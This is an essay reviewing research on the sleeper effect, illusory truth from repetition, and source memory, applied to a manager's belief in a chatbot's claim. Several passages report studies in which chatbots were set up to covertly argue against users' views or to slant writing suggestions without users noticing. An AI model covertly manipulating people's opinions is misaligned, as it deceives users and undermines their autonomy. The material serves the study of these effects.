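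Hovland and Weiss tested this idea in 1951. Participants read articles on subjects such as atomic submarines and antihistamines, each attributed to a trustworthy or untrustworthy source. Over time, the trustworthy sources lost influence, while the untrustworthy ones kept theirs or gained a little. But most participants could still name the source. Hovland and Weiss concluded that people remember both the content and the source but lose the connection between them. Hovland and two co-authors later wrote that a person may "remember what was said without thinking about who said it".

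The gains were small. In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) calculated gains of 0.13 to 0.32 standard deviations for the four articles used in 1951. An effect of 0.2 counts as small, and each of the four gains could have been due to chance.

Later researchers had trouble finding any gain. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) describes a 1971 review of 13 experiments that found little evidence of a gain. Gillig and Greenwald then ran seven tests with 656 people, published in 1974, and a distrusted message gained influence in none of them. Another review from those years recommended that researchers accept that the effect did not exist.

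### A rise in belief or a smaller gap

Part of the confusion was about what counts as a sleeper effect. The table gives made-up ratings, from 0 to 100, of how much people agreed with a claim right after reading it and six weeks later.

| Pattern | Trusted source | Distrusted source | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute sleeper effect | 60 → 50 | 42 → 50 | 40 → 40 |
| Relative: the doubted claim holds steady | 60 → 50 | 42 → 42 | 40 → 40 |
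| Relative: everyone's opinion drifts | 60 → 50 | 42 → 46 | 40 → 44 |
| Fading boomerang effect | 60 → 50 | 30 → 40 | 40 → 40 |

In an absolute sleeper effect, people's belief in the doubted claim rises over time, and by more than it does among people who never read the claim. In the second row, the gap between the sources shrinks from 18 points to 8, although nobody believes the claim more than before. In the third row, belief in the doubted claim rises, but just as much among people who read nothing, so the message can't be the reason. In the last row, the message at first turns people against the claim, and this reaction then wears off.

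Gillig and Greenwald found the relative effect but not the absolute one. Only an absolute effect would mean that the chatbot's answer had influenced the manager from the start and her doubt had masked it. To detect an absolute effect, researchers have to question people at least twice and include a group that never reads the message.

In 1978, Gruder and colleagues described further requirements for a fair test. The message must be persuasive by itself, and the discounting cue must at first cancel its effect completely. People must then stop connecting the cue with the message while the message still has some persuasive force. Using an article that argued against the four-day working week, they found absolute sleeper effects only when these conditions were met.

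### A lost link or a doubt that fades faster

Pratkanis and colleagues ran 17 experiments to find a procedure that reliably makes doubted claims gain belief with time. The first 16 had 478 participants, who read series of short messages on a computer and gave their opinions of each one immediately or after up to 20 further steps, so the delays lasted minutes rather than weeks. In the first four experiments, the messages praised invented brands, and a line above each one named either the manufacturer or the magazine *Consumer Reports* as the source. The difference in opinion between the two sources' messages narrowed with delay, but the manufacturer's claims did not become more persuasive.

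The researchers then tried naming the source after the message. Over the 16 experiments, belief rose by an average of 0.065 on their measure of effect size when the cue came after the message, and barely changed (−0.016) when it came before or with the message. Even with the later cue, belief often did not rise. One experiment produced a clear rise, but the researchers' near-exact repeat of it did not.

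They also found that strengthening the message can remove the doubt. When participants wrote down the best argument in each message, untrustworthy sources convinced them as much as trustworthy ones did, which left no doubt to fade. In the next experiment, participants also rated the source's trustworthiness, and a weak sleeper effect of borderline significance appeared.

The last experiment repeated Gruder and colleagues' procedure with a six-week delay. Students read the article against the four-day week, and some then read an editor's note saying that new research had shown the opposite. At first, these students held about the same opinion as students who had read an unrelated article. When an interviewer telephoned them six weeks later, their agreement with the article had reliably increased. Students who had read the note before the article showed no such increase.

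The interviewers also asked the students where they had recently come across the subject. Half of those who had read the article mentioned the experiment, but only 8.4% could recall what was in the note. So people can remember where they read something and forget why they shouldn't believe it. The manager, too, could remember that the claim came from a chatbot but no longer see that as a reason to doubt it.

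Pratkanis and colleagues doubt that a lost link between message and cue explains their results, because that link should weaken whether the message or the cue came first. They propose that the two work like opposing messages that lose force at different rates. A cue that comes last has a strong effect at first but fades sooner than the message does. If the cue comes first, people argue with the message as they read it, so it persuades them less, and they are more likely to remember the two together. The researchers concede that the older explanation would also fit the results if a later cue were more weakly linked to the message.

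Reminding the manager that a chatbot made the claim should restore her doubt if she has only lost the link between the two, but it may do little if the doubt itself has weakened. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* describes an experiment that fits the second explanation. Sensational headlines made readers believe the information less at first, but belief had risen two weeks later, even among those the researchers reminded of the headline.

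But memory for the cue does seem to matter. Kumkale and Albarracín found 11 data sets that reported how many participants remembered the cue, and the sleeper effect was larger in those where fewer did.

### A simple model of faster decay

A formula can show how two fading influences produce a rise. Let *m* be the initial effect of the message and *c* the initial effect of the cue. The message loses force at rate *a* per day and the cue at rate *b*. The change in belief after *t* days is then

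B(t) = m·e^(−at) − c·e^(−bt)

Belief rises at first only if *bc* is greater than *am*, meaning that the doubt loses more force per day at the start than the message does. This model is an illustration that researchers have not fitted to data. The numbers below are invented and based on *m* = 10, *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.1.

| Day | No doubt (*c* = 0) | Slight doubt (*c* = 1) | Strong doubt (*c* = 8) |
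|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| 14 | 7.6 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| 42 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

For the reader with strong doubt, belief rises from 2 to about 5.6 in two weeks, peaks around day 17 and then declines. For the readers with slight or no doubt, belief only falls, even though slight doubt fades as quickly as strong doubt. At these rates, a sleeper effect can occur only if the cue cancels more than a fifth of the message's effect. After six weeks, all three readers believe the claim about equally.

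### Conditions and effect sizes

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. On average, messages from trusted sources lost 0.21 standard deviations of influence between the two measurements, while messages with a discounting cue (a reason to doubt them) gained 0.08. But the opinions of people who had read no message also moved by 0.08 in the same direction. The average sleeper effect was therefore only relative, meaning that doubted messages held their influence better than trusted ones but gained none beyond the change seen without a message.

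The results behind this average varied widely between studies. The next table shows how much belief in discounted messages changed depending on when readers received the cue and how able or motivated they were to think about the message.

| Readers | Cue before the message | Cue after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Read the message once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Read it more than once | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Topic had little bearing on their lives | −0.01 | 0.09 |
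| Topic mattered to them | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Knew little or a moderate amount about it | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| Knew a lot about it | 0.02 | 0.25 |

When the cue came last and readers were able and motivated to think, belief rose by about 0.25, reliably more than among people who had read no message. This is a small absolute sleeper effect. The people most at risk are therefore those who study a claim closely and only then learn of a reason to doubt it, rather than those who skim it.

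This conclusion depends heavily on one article, which argued against the four-day week. Of the ten data sets that combined a late cue with a topic that mattered to readers, at least eight used this article. Gruder and colleagues also tried a message about turning at red lights, and it produced no rise.

Kumkale and Albarracín also found larger rises when the cue had suppressed the message more completely at the start, which fits the model. They acknowledge that this may be partly a statistical necessity, since low first ratings have more room to rise.

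For chatbots, the kind of cue may matter most. Belief rose by 0.22 when a disclaimer said the message was wrong, but by only 0.02 when the source was untrustworthy. Timing explains part of the difference, because disclaimers always came last. When readers learned last that the source was untrustworthy, belief rose by 0.09, which could have been due to chance. "A chatbot wrote this" is information about a source and doesn't tell the manager that the claim about trays is false.

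### Weak arguments from a trusted source

People can also discount a message because its arguments are poor. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *'Sleeper effect' accounts for durability of weak messages from credible sources* describes an experiment by Albarracín, Kumkale and Patrick Poyner-Del Vento. Participants read two advertisements for an invented party in a student election. One gave the party's arguments, which were either strong or weak, and the other presented its candidates as either credible or not. Weak arguments from credible candidates gained influence over time if participants had focused more on the candidates than on the issues.

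In this version, the reader's good opinion of the source outlasts her memory of the flaw. For people who trust chatbots, this version may fit better than the classic one. If the manager thinks her chatbot is knowledgeable but notices that it gave no figures for the savings, she may later remember that a good source recommended removing the trays and forget that it offered no evidence. Researchers have not yet tested this with a chatbot.

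### Is a chatbot's message strong enough?

The classic sleeper effect can occur with a chatbot's claim only if the claim is persuasive, the user discounts it because an AI made it, and this doubt fades before the claim loses its force.

Chatbots can persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with chatbots instructed to change their minds. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

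Passing remarks have much less effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot built by the researchers. For eight weeks, it covertly argued against some participants' opinions of a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 achieved by a single, openly persuasive conversation. The claim about trays was more than a passing remark because it directly answered the manager's question about food waste, but the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade her.

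### Do people discount what an AI wrote?

The second requirement is doubtful. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

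Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. Participants who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups judged the message about equally accurate. Nearly all of those shown the label had noticed it, since 94.6% believed that an AI was the author.

The 95% confidence interval still allows for the label reducing persuasion by up to 1.73 points, a little under a fifth of the average shift. With the decay rates in the illustrative model, even that reduction would be too small to make persuasion rise later.

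Several features of the experiment could have hidden a discount. The label credited an *expert* AI model, which gave participants little reason for distrust. Of the participants who saw no label, 31% assumed that an AI had written the message, so the comparison group may have included people who already discounted it. Compared with the human label, the discount could be larger, up to 2.89 points, and older participants reacted less favorably to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people have firm views. They also questioned everyone in a single session, so the experiment can't show how any doubt would have changed over time.

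Other studies have found some discounting. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people who recognized which of two advertisements an AI had made were less likely to prefer it. But they may have assumed that the AI made the advertisement they liked less. In the *Journal of Science Communication*, Lin and Zhang tested labels on true and false science texts with 433 participants. An AI label made true texts less credible and false ones more credible. If that pattern is general, AI labels create doubt only about true statements, and people's beliefs would become more accurate as that doubt faded.

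The timing of disclosure may also matter. Preliminary results from 997 people in *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) indicate that naming an AI at the top of a news article did not change the article's credibility, but revealing afterwards that an AI had secretly been involved lowered the credibility of both the article and its source. Readers may have been reacting to the concealment rather than to the AI, but they learned the reason for doubt after the message, which is the order that favors a sleeper effect.

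A person who opens a chatbot knows from the start that an AI will answer, and belief has usually not risen over time when people learn the source before reading the claim. A rise seems more likely when someone reads a colleague's memo, finds it convincing and then hears that a chatbot wrote it. It could also follow a late correction, for example if the manager accepts the claim about trays and then reads that the chatbot has made serious errors on similar questions. This doesn't settle where a chatbot should place a disclaimer, since a warning also has to work when people first read it.

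### Warnings that wear off

If people do discount a statement, there is reason to expect that they will discount it less over time. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, showed Americans 15 news headlines, three of them invented. A warning that an invented headline was false appeared before it, directly below it, or only after participants had rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. Two weeks later, 418 participants rated most of the headlines again, without warnings.

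In the first session, participants who saw the warning beforehand rated invented headlines that suited their politics 1.28 points lower than did those who had not yet seen one. The difference was 0.73 points for headlines that didn't suit their politics. Two weeks later, early warnings had no reliable advantage over late ones, and participants again found headlines that suited their politics more believable. At the end, they judged an average of 1.36 of the three invented headlines to be true.

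This looks like a sleeper effect, and it occurred even when the warning came first, which would not be expected from the meta-analysis. But every participant had received a warning by the second session, so the study can't show how much the warnings still protected them compared with people who never saw one. Participants also saw the headlines again, and repetition can make a statement seem truer.

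About one in five participants also mistook the source, saying they had come across at least one of the invented stories outside the survey, which was impossible. Their belief in the stories rose significantly more between the sessions than other participants' did. They may have mistaken the familiarity of a headline from the survey for independent confirmation, or they may have believed a story and inferred that they must have read it elsewhere.

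Belief in a claim can also rise over time for reasons unrelated to a warning. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, corrections became less effective over a week, but people who had never been told the false explanation also relied on it more after the delay. The researchers suggest that people went by what seemed plausible as their memory of the reports faded. The manager might likewise come to believe the claim about trays because it sounds sensible, not because the chatbot made it.

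### AI persuasion after weeks and months

Several studies have questioned people again some time after they talked with an AI. These studies show whether the AI's influence lasts, but none gave participants a reason to doubt the AI and then tracked that doubt.

Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Costello and colleagues used conversations with GPT-4 to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the change lasted at least two months. These effects persisted, but a sleeper effect would require the influence to have grown.

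*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up, in which 2,782 participants rated their opinions again five to ten months after political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The illustrative model is too simple to fit the 2025 and 2026 results. At the first month's rate of fading, only about 1% of the effect would be left after five months, but the AI had kept about 14% of its effect after five to ten. Persuasion apparently fades quickly at first and then more slowly.

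In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect, measured against a control group, was practically the same two weeks later as on the day of the conversation.

One study does report that an AI's influence grew over two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of acts such as promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot that tried to change their judgment, and others with one that avoided moral questions. Teng and colleagues base their claim of a growing effect on standardized effect sizes, which were larger at the two-week follow-up.

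The ratings don't support this. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on a nine-point scale, and to 6.81 two weeks later. The second drop, of 0.17 points, could have been due to chance. Ratings of the cases participants had discussed with the neutral chatbot fell by the same amount over those two weeks, so there is no sign that the persuasive chatbot caused it. When the persuasive chatbot had argued for a stricter judgment, ratings rose slightly further over the two weeks, but that change was not reliable either. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing and had no particular reason to discount either one.

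No study so far appears to show a true sleeper effect for statements by an AI. To test for one, researchers would need a persuasive AI text and a reason to doubt it that clearly lowers belief at first, such as a notice after the text that the model often gets the subject wrong. They would have to compare readers who get the notice with readers who don't and with people who never see the text, immediately and some weeks later. If they also asked participants where each claim came from and what the notice had said, they could find out whether belief rises only in people who have forgotten that the claim came from an AI, or also in people who remember this but no longer doubt the claim.

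## Belief change without any mistake about the source

Three weeks after her chat, the manager might believe the claim about trays more than before and still know exactly where she got it. The chatbot may have repeated the claim in every answer about food waste until it sounded like common knowledge, or she may have convinced herself by writing a page in favor of the plan.

### Why repeated statements seem truer

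People tend to rate statements they have encountered before as truer than similar new ones, even though repetition adds no evidence. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes the first demonstration, from 1977, in which Hasher and colleagues had college students rate 60 statements over three sessions, two weeks apart. The students judged repeated statements more valid than those that appeared only once, whether the statements were true or false.

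The usual explanation is fluency, the ease with which people take something in. A sentence is easier to read the second time, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. They misjudge why the sentence is easy to read, but may still remember correctly who wrote it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) describes another, compatible explanation, in which repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, such as trays and waste, so the statement fits together better the next time.

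Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, note that inferring truth from repetition makes sense when most of what people hear is true. But if one chatbot tells the manager the same thing four times, she still has only one source.

### Remembering which source lied

In *Dissociation of Processes in Belief*, Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) separated the effect of remembering a statement's source from the effect of finding the statement familiar. They paired statements with sources that participants knew to be truthful or untruthful. A participant might later call a truthful source's statement true because she remembered the source or because the statement seemed familiar. If she remembered that a statement came from an untruthful source, she would call it false, so only familiarity could lead her to call an untruthful source's statement true.

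Let *R* be the probability that she remembers the source, and *F* the probability that familiarity makes the statement seem true when she doesn't. Then

P("true" | truthful source) = *R* + (1 − *R*)*F*

P("true" | untruthful source) = (1 − *R*)*F*

and the difference between the two is *R*. As a made-up example, suppose that people call 75% of the truthful source's statements true, 50% of the untruthful source's and 40% of new ones. *R* is then 0.25, and *F* is 0.50 / 0.75, or about 0.67. These people believe a known liar's statements more than statements they have never seen. If they remembered the source half the time and *F* stayed the same, they would call only 33% of the liar's statements true, which is less than for new ones.

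Begg, Anas and Farinacci found that participants rated statements from untruthful sources as truer than new statements, unless the sources were especially memorable. When the researchers made it harder for participants to use their memory of the source, that memory had less influence, but the influence of familiarity stayed the same. So familiarity can raise belief whether or not people remember the source.

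*fMRI Evidence for the Role of Recollection in Suppressing Misattribution Errors* gives source memory a larger role. It points out that the illusory truth effect increases when source memory gets worse, for example because people do a second task while studying or the sources are hard to tell apart. This is compatible with the 1992 results, since people who remember that a liar made a statement can resist believing it just because it is familiar. But remembering the source doesn't protect them in this way if they see nothing wrong with it.

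Even a source's bad reputation may do little in practice to stop people from believing its claims. In the five experiments in *Reading is believing* (2011), undergraduates read statements from a reliable source and an unreliable one. They rated statements they had read several times as more valid than those they had read once or never, regardless of the source. It made no difference whether they learned about the unreliable source before or after reading. But they remembered little about where the statements came from, so the result can't show how they would have rated an unreliable source's claims if they had remembered the source well.

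Much therefore depends on whether users doubt a claim because it came from a chatbot. The labeling experiment by Gallegos and colleagues suggests that many don't. Repetition could still persuade these users even if they remember perfectly that a chatbot made the claim.

### Does the effect grow as people forget the source?

According to the source dissociation account, the illusory truth effect occurs because people forget where they encountered a statement, still find it familiar, and attribute it to another source that they find more believable. The effect should therefore grow over time as people forget sources, much as belief grows in the sleeper effect. Explanations based on fluency and familiarity predict that the effect should shrink, because both fade.

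Henderson and colleagues tested these predictions with British adults recruited online. Participants first sorted 64 trivia statements by topic, such as geography or sports. The researchers had chosen statements that people were unsure about, and half were false. Participants then rated 16 of these statements and 16 new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). They did the same with other statements a day, a week and a month later. No statement appeared in more than one test, so earlier tests could not make it more familiar. The researchers analyzed data from 567 people, 507 of them in the final test.

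| Delay | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

The effect was reliable at every delay but kept shrinking, and only about a fifth of it was left after a month. The share of participants who rated repeated statements higher on average fell from 75% in the first test to 61% in the last. Henderson and colleagues conclude that this decline is the opposite of what source dissociation predicts.

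The result doesn't rule out that forgetting the source plays some part, because familiarity fades over the same period. If familiarity sways only people who have forgotten the source, the effect depends on how many have forgotten it and on how familiar the statement still seems. If twice as many people had forgotten the source after a month, familiarity's influence on each of them would have to fall to about a tenth for the total effect to fall to a fifth. The researchers did not ask participants where they had seen the statements, so the data can't confirm or exclude this. They also gave participants no reason to distrust the statements at the start, so forgetting the source could not remove any doubt.

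Earlier experiments that varied the delay produced conflicting results. Nadarevic and Erdfelder found no effect after ten minutes but a clear one after a week, while Silva and colleagues found a larger effect after a few minutes than after a week. Henderson and colleagues suspect that seemingly minor differences in design matter a lot at short delays.

### The average over 182 studies

Ye and colleagues combined 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants in total. After they corrected for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). The table breaks this down by delay and by whether participants received a cue that a statement was true or false when they first saw it. The cues included labels, feedback, wording such as "it is unlikely that" and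 information about the source's reliability.

| Studies with | Effect in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 |
| A delay within the same day | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| A delay of up to a week | 0.36 | 0.21 to 0.50 |
| A delay of more than a week | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 |
| No cue | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| A cue that the statement was true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 |
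| A cue that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

The average effect does not decline steadily with delay. When Ye and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the studies, the only reliable difference between delays was that the effect was smaller later on the same day than within the following week. This is slightly closer to what source dissociation predicts, but comparing studies with different tasks is a poor way to measure the effect of time. Henderson and colleagues tested the same people at every delay with the same kind of task, so the decline they found is better evidence, although it comes from a single experiment.

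The task people do while reading may explain some of the disagreement. The effect was only 0.10 when participants judged whether statements were true on first reading them, compared with 0.42 when they did something irrelevant and 0.47 when they just read or listened. According to Ye and colleagues, the protection from judging truth seems to wear off after about two days. The effect would then grow during the first week for a reason unrelated to confusing sources.

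Cues that a statement was false had a much larger influence than delay. On average they reversed the effect, so people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. But a general warning that some of the statements might be false made no reliable difference, whether participants received it before reading or before the test. The notice that a chatbot can make mistakes resembles these warnings, because it doesn't say which answers are wrong.

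The type of cue also seemed to matter. Telling people that a source was unreliable reduced the effect by an estimated 0.73, and waiting until the end of the list to tell them which statements were false reduced it by an estimated 1.12. Some of these estimates are based on very few results (seven for the delayed feedback), and Ye and colleagues advise caution.

### Repetition in a chat

A chatbot may state a claim, elaborate on it and repeat it in a closing summary. If the manager asks a related question the next week, she may read the claim again, and perhaps once more in an AI summary above her search results. The chatbot will often change the wording, but this probably does little to weaken the effect. In the meta-analysis, the effect was 0.63 when only the meaning was repeated and 0.36 when the exact words were, though the difference was not reliable.

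No experiment seems to have had users rate how true a chatbot's statements were after those statements were repeated to them. The closest is *Registered report* (Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues, 2026), in which participants saw genuine and AI-generated images and found repeated images of both kinds more credible than new ones. But an image makes a different kind of claim from a sentence, and the participants weren't having a conversation. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* is about repetition effects in language models' own ratings, so it can't show how people respond to what a model repeats.

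A chatbot's repetition may also not work exactly like repetition in a list of trivia, because the manager asked for the information and can see that the chatbot is repeating itself. If she notices that the claim sounds familiar because she read it two minutes ago, she could discount that familiarity. But recognizing a repeated claim may not be enough, since Henderson and colleagues' participants showed the largest effect in the first test, when they should have been most aware of the repetition.

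Repetition can also cause source errors, which makes it harder to tell the two explanations apart. In experiments described in PsyPost's *Does repeated information trick us into thinking we knew it all along?*, participants more often said they had already known a statement if the researchers had repeated it. Very few withdrew the claim when the researchers asked how they knew it and offered answers such as radio, television and the internet. So a user who hears something from a chatbot several times might believe it more and also wrongly think she learned it elsewhere, without the source error causing the stronger belief.

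### Writing an essay with an opinionated assistant

The manager may also come to believe the claim by arguing for it herself. An AI writing assistant can influence what she argues by suggesting how to finish her sentences.

In an early study of this, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The researchers gave the others an assistant, based on GPT-3 and set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Whenever a writer paused for three quarters of a second, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept one word at a time by pressing a key.

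Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% in full from the assistant, and about a quarter took none of its suggestions. The assistant still roughly doubled the odds that a sentence supported the assistant's position. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the favorable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The two assistants shifted opinions by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, both small effects.

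Few writers noticed the slant. Of those who agreed with the assistant's side, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Writers who agreed with the assistant were more likely to say that it had inspired or changed their argument (34% against about 20%).

The researchers waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought about social media beforehand, because participants asked earlier might have felt committed to their answers. These recalled opinions also leaned toward the assistant's side, by 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers had assigned the assistants at random, so the groups should have started with similar opinions. Some participants apparently misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one, which would make a change of mind hard to notice. They could make this error even if they remembered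 every word the assistant had suggested.

### Larger shifts and useless warnings

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four others extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 participants, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In one, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favor such tests. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the assistant. Participants then gave their opinions on testing and, to hide the study's purpose, on unrelated topics.

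People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone, a difference of about an eighth of the scale's full range. Reading the list of arguments had a weaker effect.

Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Comparing them with everyone who wrote alone isn't quite fair, because they selected themselves into this group. But if they rejected the suggestions mainly because they disagreed, as seems to have been common in the 2023 experiment, they would have started further from the AI's position, and the comparison would understate how far they moved.

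The other experiment avoided this problem by measuring opinions weeks before the task. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The opinions of participants who had the assistant moved toward its side, while the opinions of those without it did not change.

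According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. The researchers expected people who knew about the bias to resist it, so in the second experiment they warned some participants beforehand and told others right after writing. Neither reduced the shift in views. "Nothing helped," says the senior researcher, Mor Naaman, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

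Warnings have reduced AI's influence in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on an economic question. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation. It was less persuasive when participants had first read that its training data favored the opposing party. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people classified tissue samples as healthy or diseased, first with an AI that made systematic errors and then alone. A warning that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to adopt its errors.

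Users in these two experiments could tell the AI's contribution from their own and reject it, whereas a writer's essay mixes the two. That may be why the warnings failed for writers, but the experiments also differ in their topics and in the content of the warnings. People have more reason to distrust an AI when they are warned that it favors their political opponents than when they are told only that it is biased.

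### Argument, self-persuasion or a mistaken source

Writers might have changed their minds simply because the assistant gave them good reasons, which is ordinary persuasion and requires no mistake about the source. Chatbots can persuade people who know they are talking to an AI, so the arguments probably had some effect here. But if the arguments alone were responsible, reading them in a list should have been about as persuasive.

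Jakesch and colleagues give two more reasons to think that new information was not the whole explanation. First, the assistant influenced people's writing from the first sentence, whereas arguments should persuade gradually. Second, most participants did not notice the assistant's slant. Neither reason is strong. The first sentence shows what people were willing to write, not whether they believed it yet, and an argument can convince someone who doesn't know that the other side is missing.

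Self-persuasion fits the comparison with the list better. Williams-Ceci mentions three ways writing might change an opinion. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written because the mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may infer their opinion from their own words, as they might infer someone else's (self-perception). Or writing may bring one side's arguments to mind more easily than the other's, which she calls biased scanning. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

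Self-perception doesn't easily explain the change in opinion among people who accepted no suggestions, since they had no borrowed sentences from which to infer an opinion. Reading the suggestions may still have changed what they wrote or kept one side's arguments in their minds. Repetition could also have contributed, because the assistant repeated the same position whenever the writer paused. A better comparison group would read the same suggestions, as often and at the same moments, while writing about something else.

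Source misattribution is another possible explanation. A writer might mistake the assistant's argument for her own, as people do with a chatbot's ideas, and trust it more for that reason. The failed warnings don't rule this out, because being told that the assistant was biased doesn't help her identify which arguments came from it. But the participants gave their opinions in the same session, soon after seeing the suggestions, so they had little time to forget where the arguments came from. Self-persuasion explains the results with fewer assumptions.

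The explanations make different predictions about the manager:

| Explanation | Her belief should rise most if | Reminding her of the chatbot should |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | She has met the claim often | Change little, unless she distrusts the chatbot |
| Argument | She found the reasons convincing | Change little, unless she distrusts the chatbot |
| Self-persuasion | She has argued for the claim herself | Change little |
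| Source misattribution | She credits a source she trusts more | Lower her belief |

### Measuring belief and source memory together

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure belief and source memory for the same statement, in the same person, after a delay. They could show participants a chatbot's statements once or several times, give reasons for some of them, and have participants write in favor of others. Some weeks later, participants would rate how true these statements and some new ones were, and then say where they had seen each one. The ratings should come first, because a question about the source could prompt people to check their memories more carefully.

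If participants who correctly name the chatbot still rate its statements as truer than new ones, the increase doesn't require a source error. If they rate its statements as truer still when they credit them to an encyclopedia, source misattribution may have added to the increase. But some correct answers are lucky guesses, which make the difference between remembering and forgetting the source look smaller than it is. In the earlier example, the participant remembered the source of half the statements she recognized and guessed "chatbot" for 60% of the rest. Of her correct answers about the chatbot's statements, 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 62.5%, came from memory. If she rated the statements she misattributed half a point higher than those she attributed correctly, the real difference between forgetting and remembering the source would be 0.5 / 0.625, or 0.8 points.

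This calculation assumes that her beliefs don't affect her guesses about the source, but they probably do. Bell and colleagues' students tended to guess that unbelievable statements came from advertisements. Someone who already believes the claim about trays may likewise guess that she read it in an encyclopedia. Her belief would then have caused the source error rather than resulted from it.

An experiment could deal with this by telling a random half of the participants where each statement came from just before they rate it. If source errors support belief, this half should give lower ratings, especially to statements that the other half often credits to the wrong source. Statements whose source nearly everyone remembers would serve as a check, because the reminder should barely change their ratings. If both halves give the same ratings, repetition, argument or writing is the better explanation.

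*Reading is believing* came close to this, since it measured both truth ratings and memory for the source at several delays. Grady, Ditto and Loftus did some of the same with invented headlines, but neither study used a chatbot.

Nobody seems to have run the complete test with chatbots. Zindulka and colleagues asked participants who had produced an idea or sentence, but not whether it was true. Metzger and colleagues tested source memory without a long delay, but their trivia statements would suit the complete test well because participants could also rate how true the statements are.

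*Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* collected both kinds of answer from the same people. The note about ChatGPT did not change how trustworthy they found the nutrition text. But they rated the text immediately and as a whole, not claim by claim. Asking the same 774 people about single sentences from the text a few weeks later could have supplied much of the missing evidence.

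## When losing the source makes a belief worse

Few people can say how they learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and nobody faults them for it. If the manager still believes the claim about trays but can't say who made it, it isn't obvious that she has done anything wrong. Some philosophers think people should hold a belief only if they can still give reasons for it, while others think people can reasonably keep most beliefs after forgetting the reasons.

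### Keeping the belief and dropping the reasons

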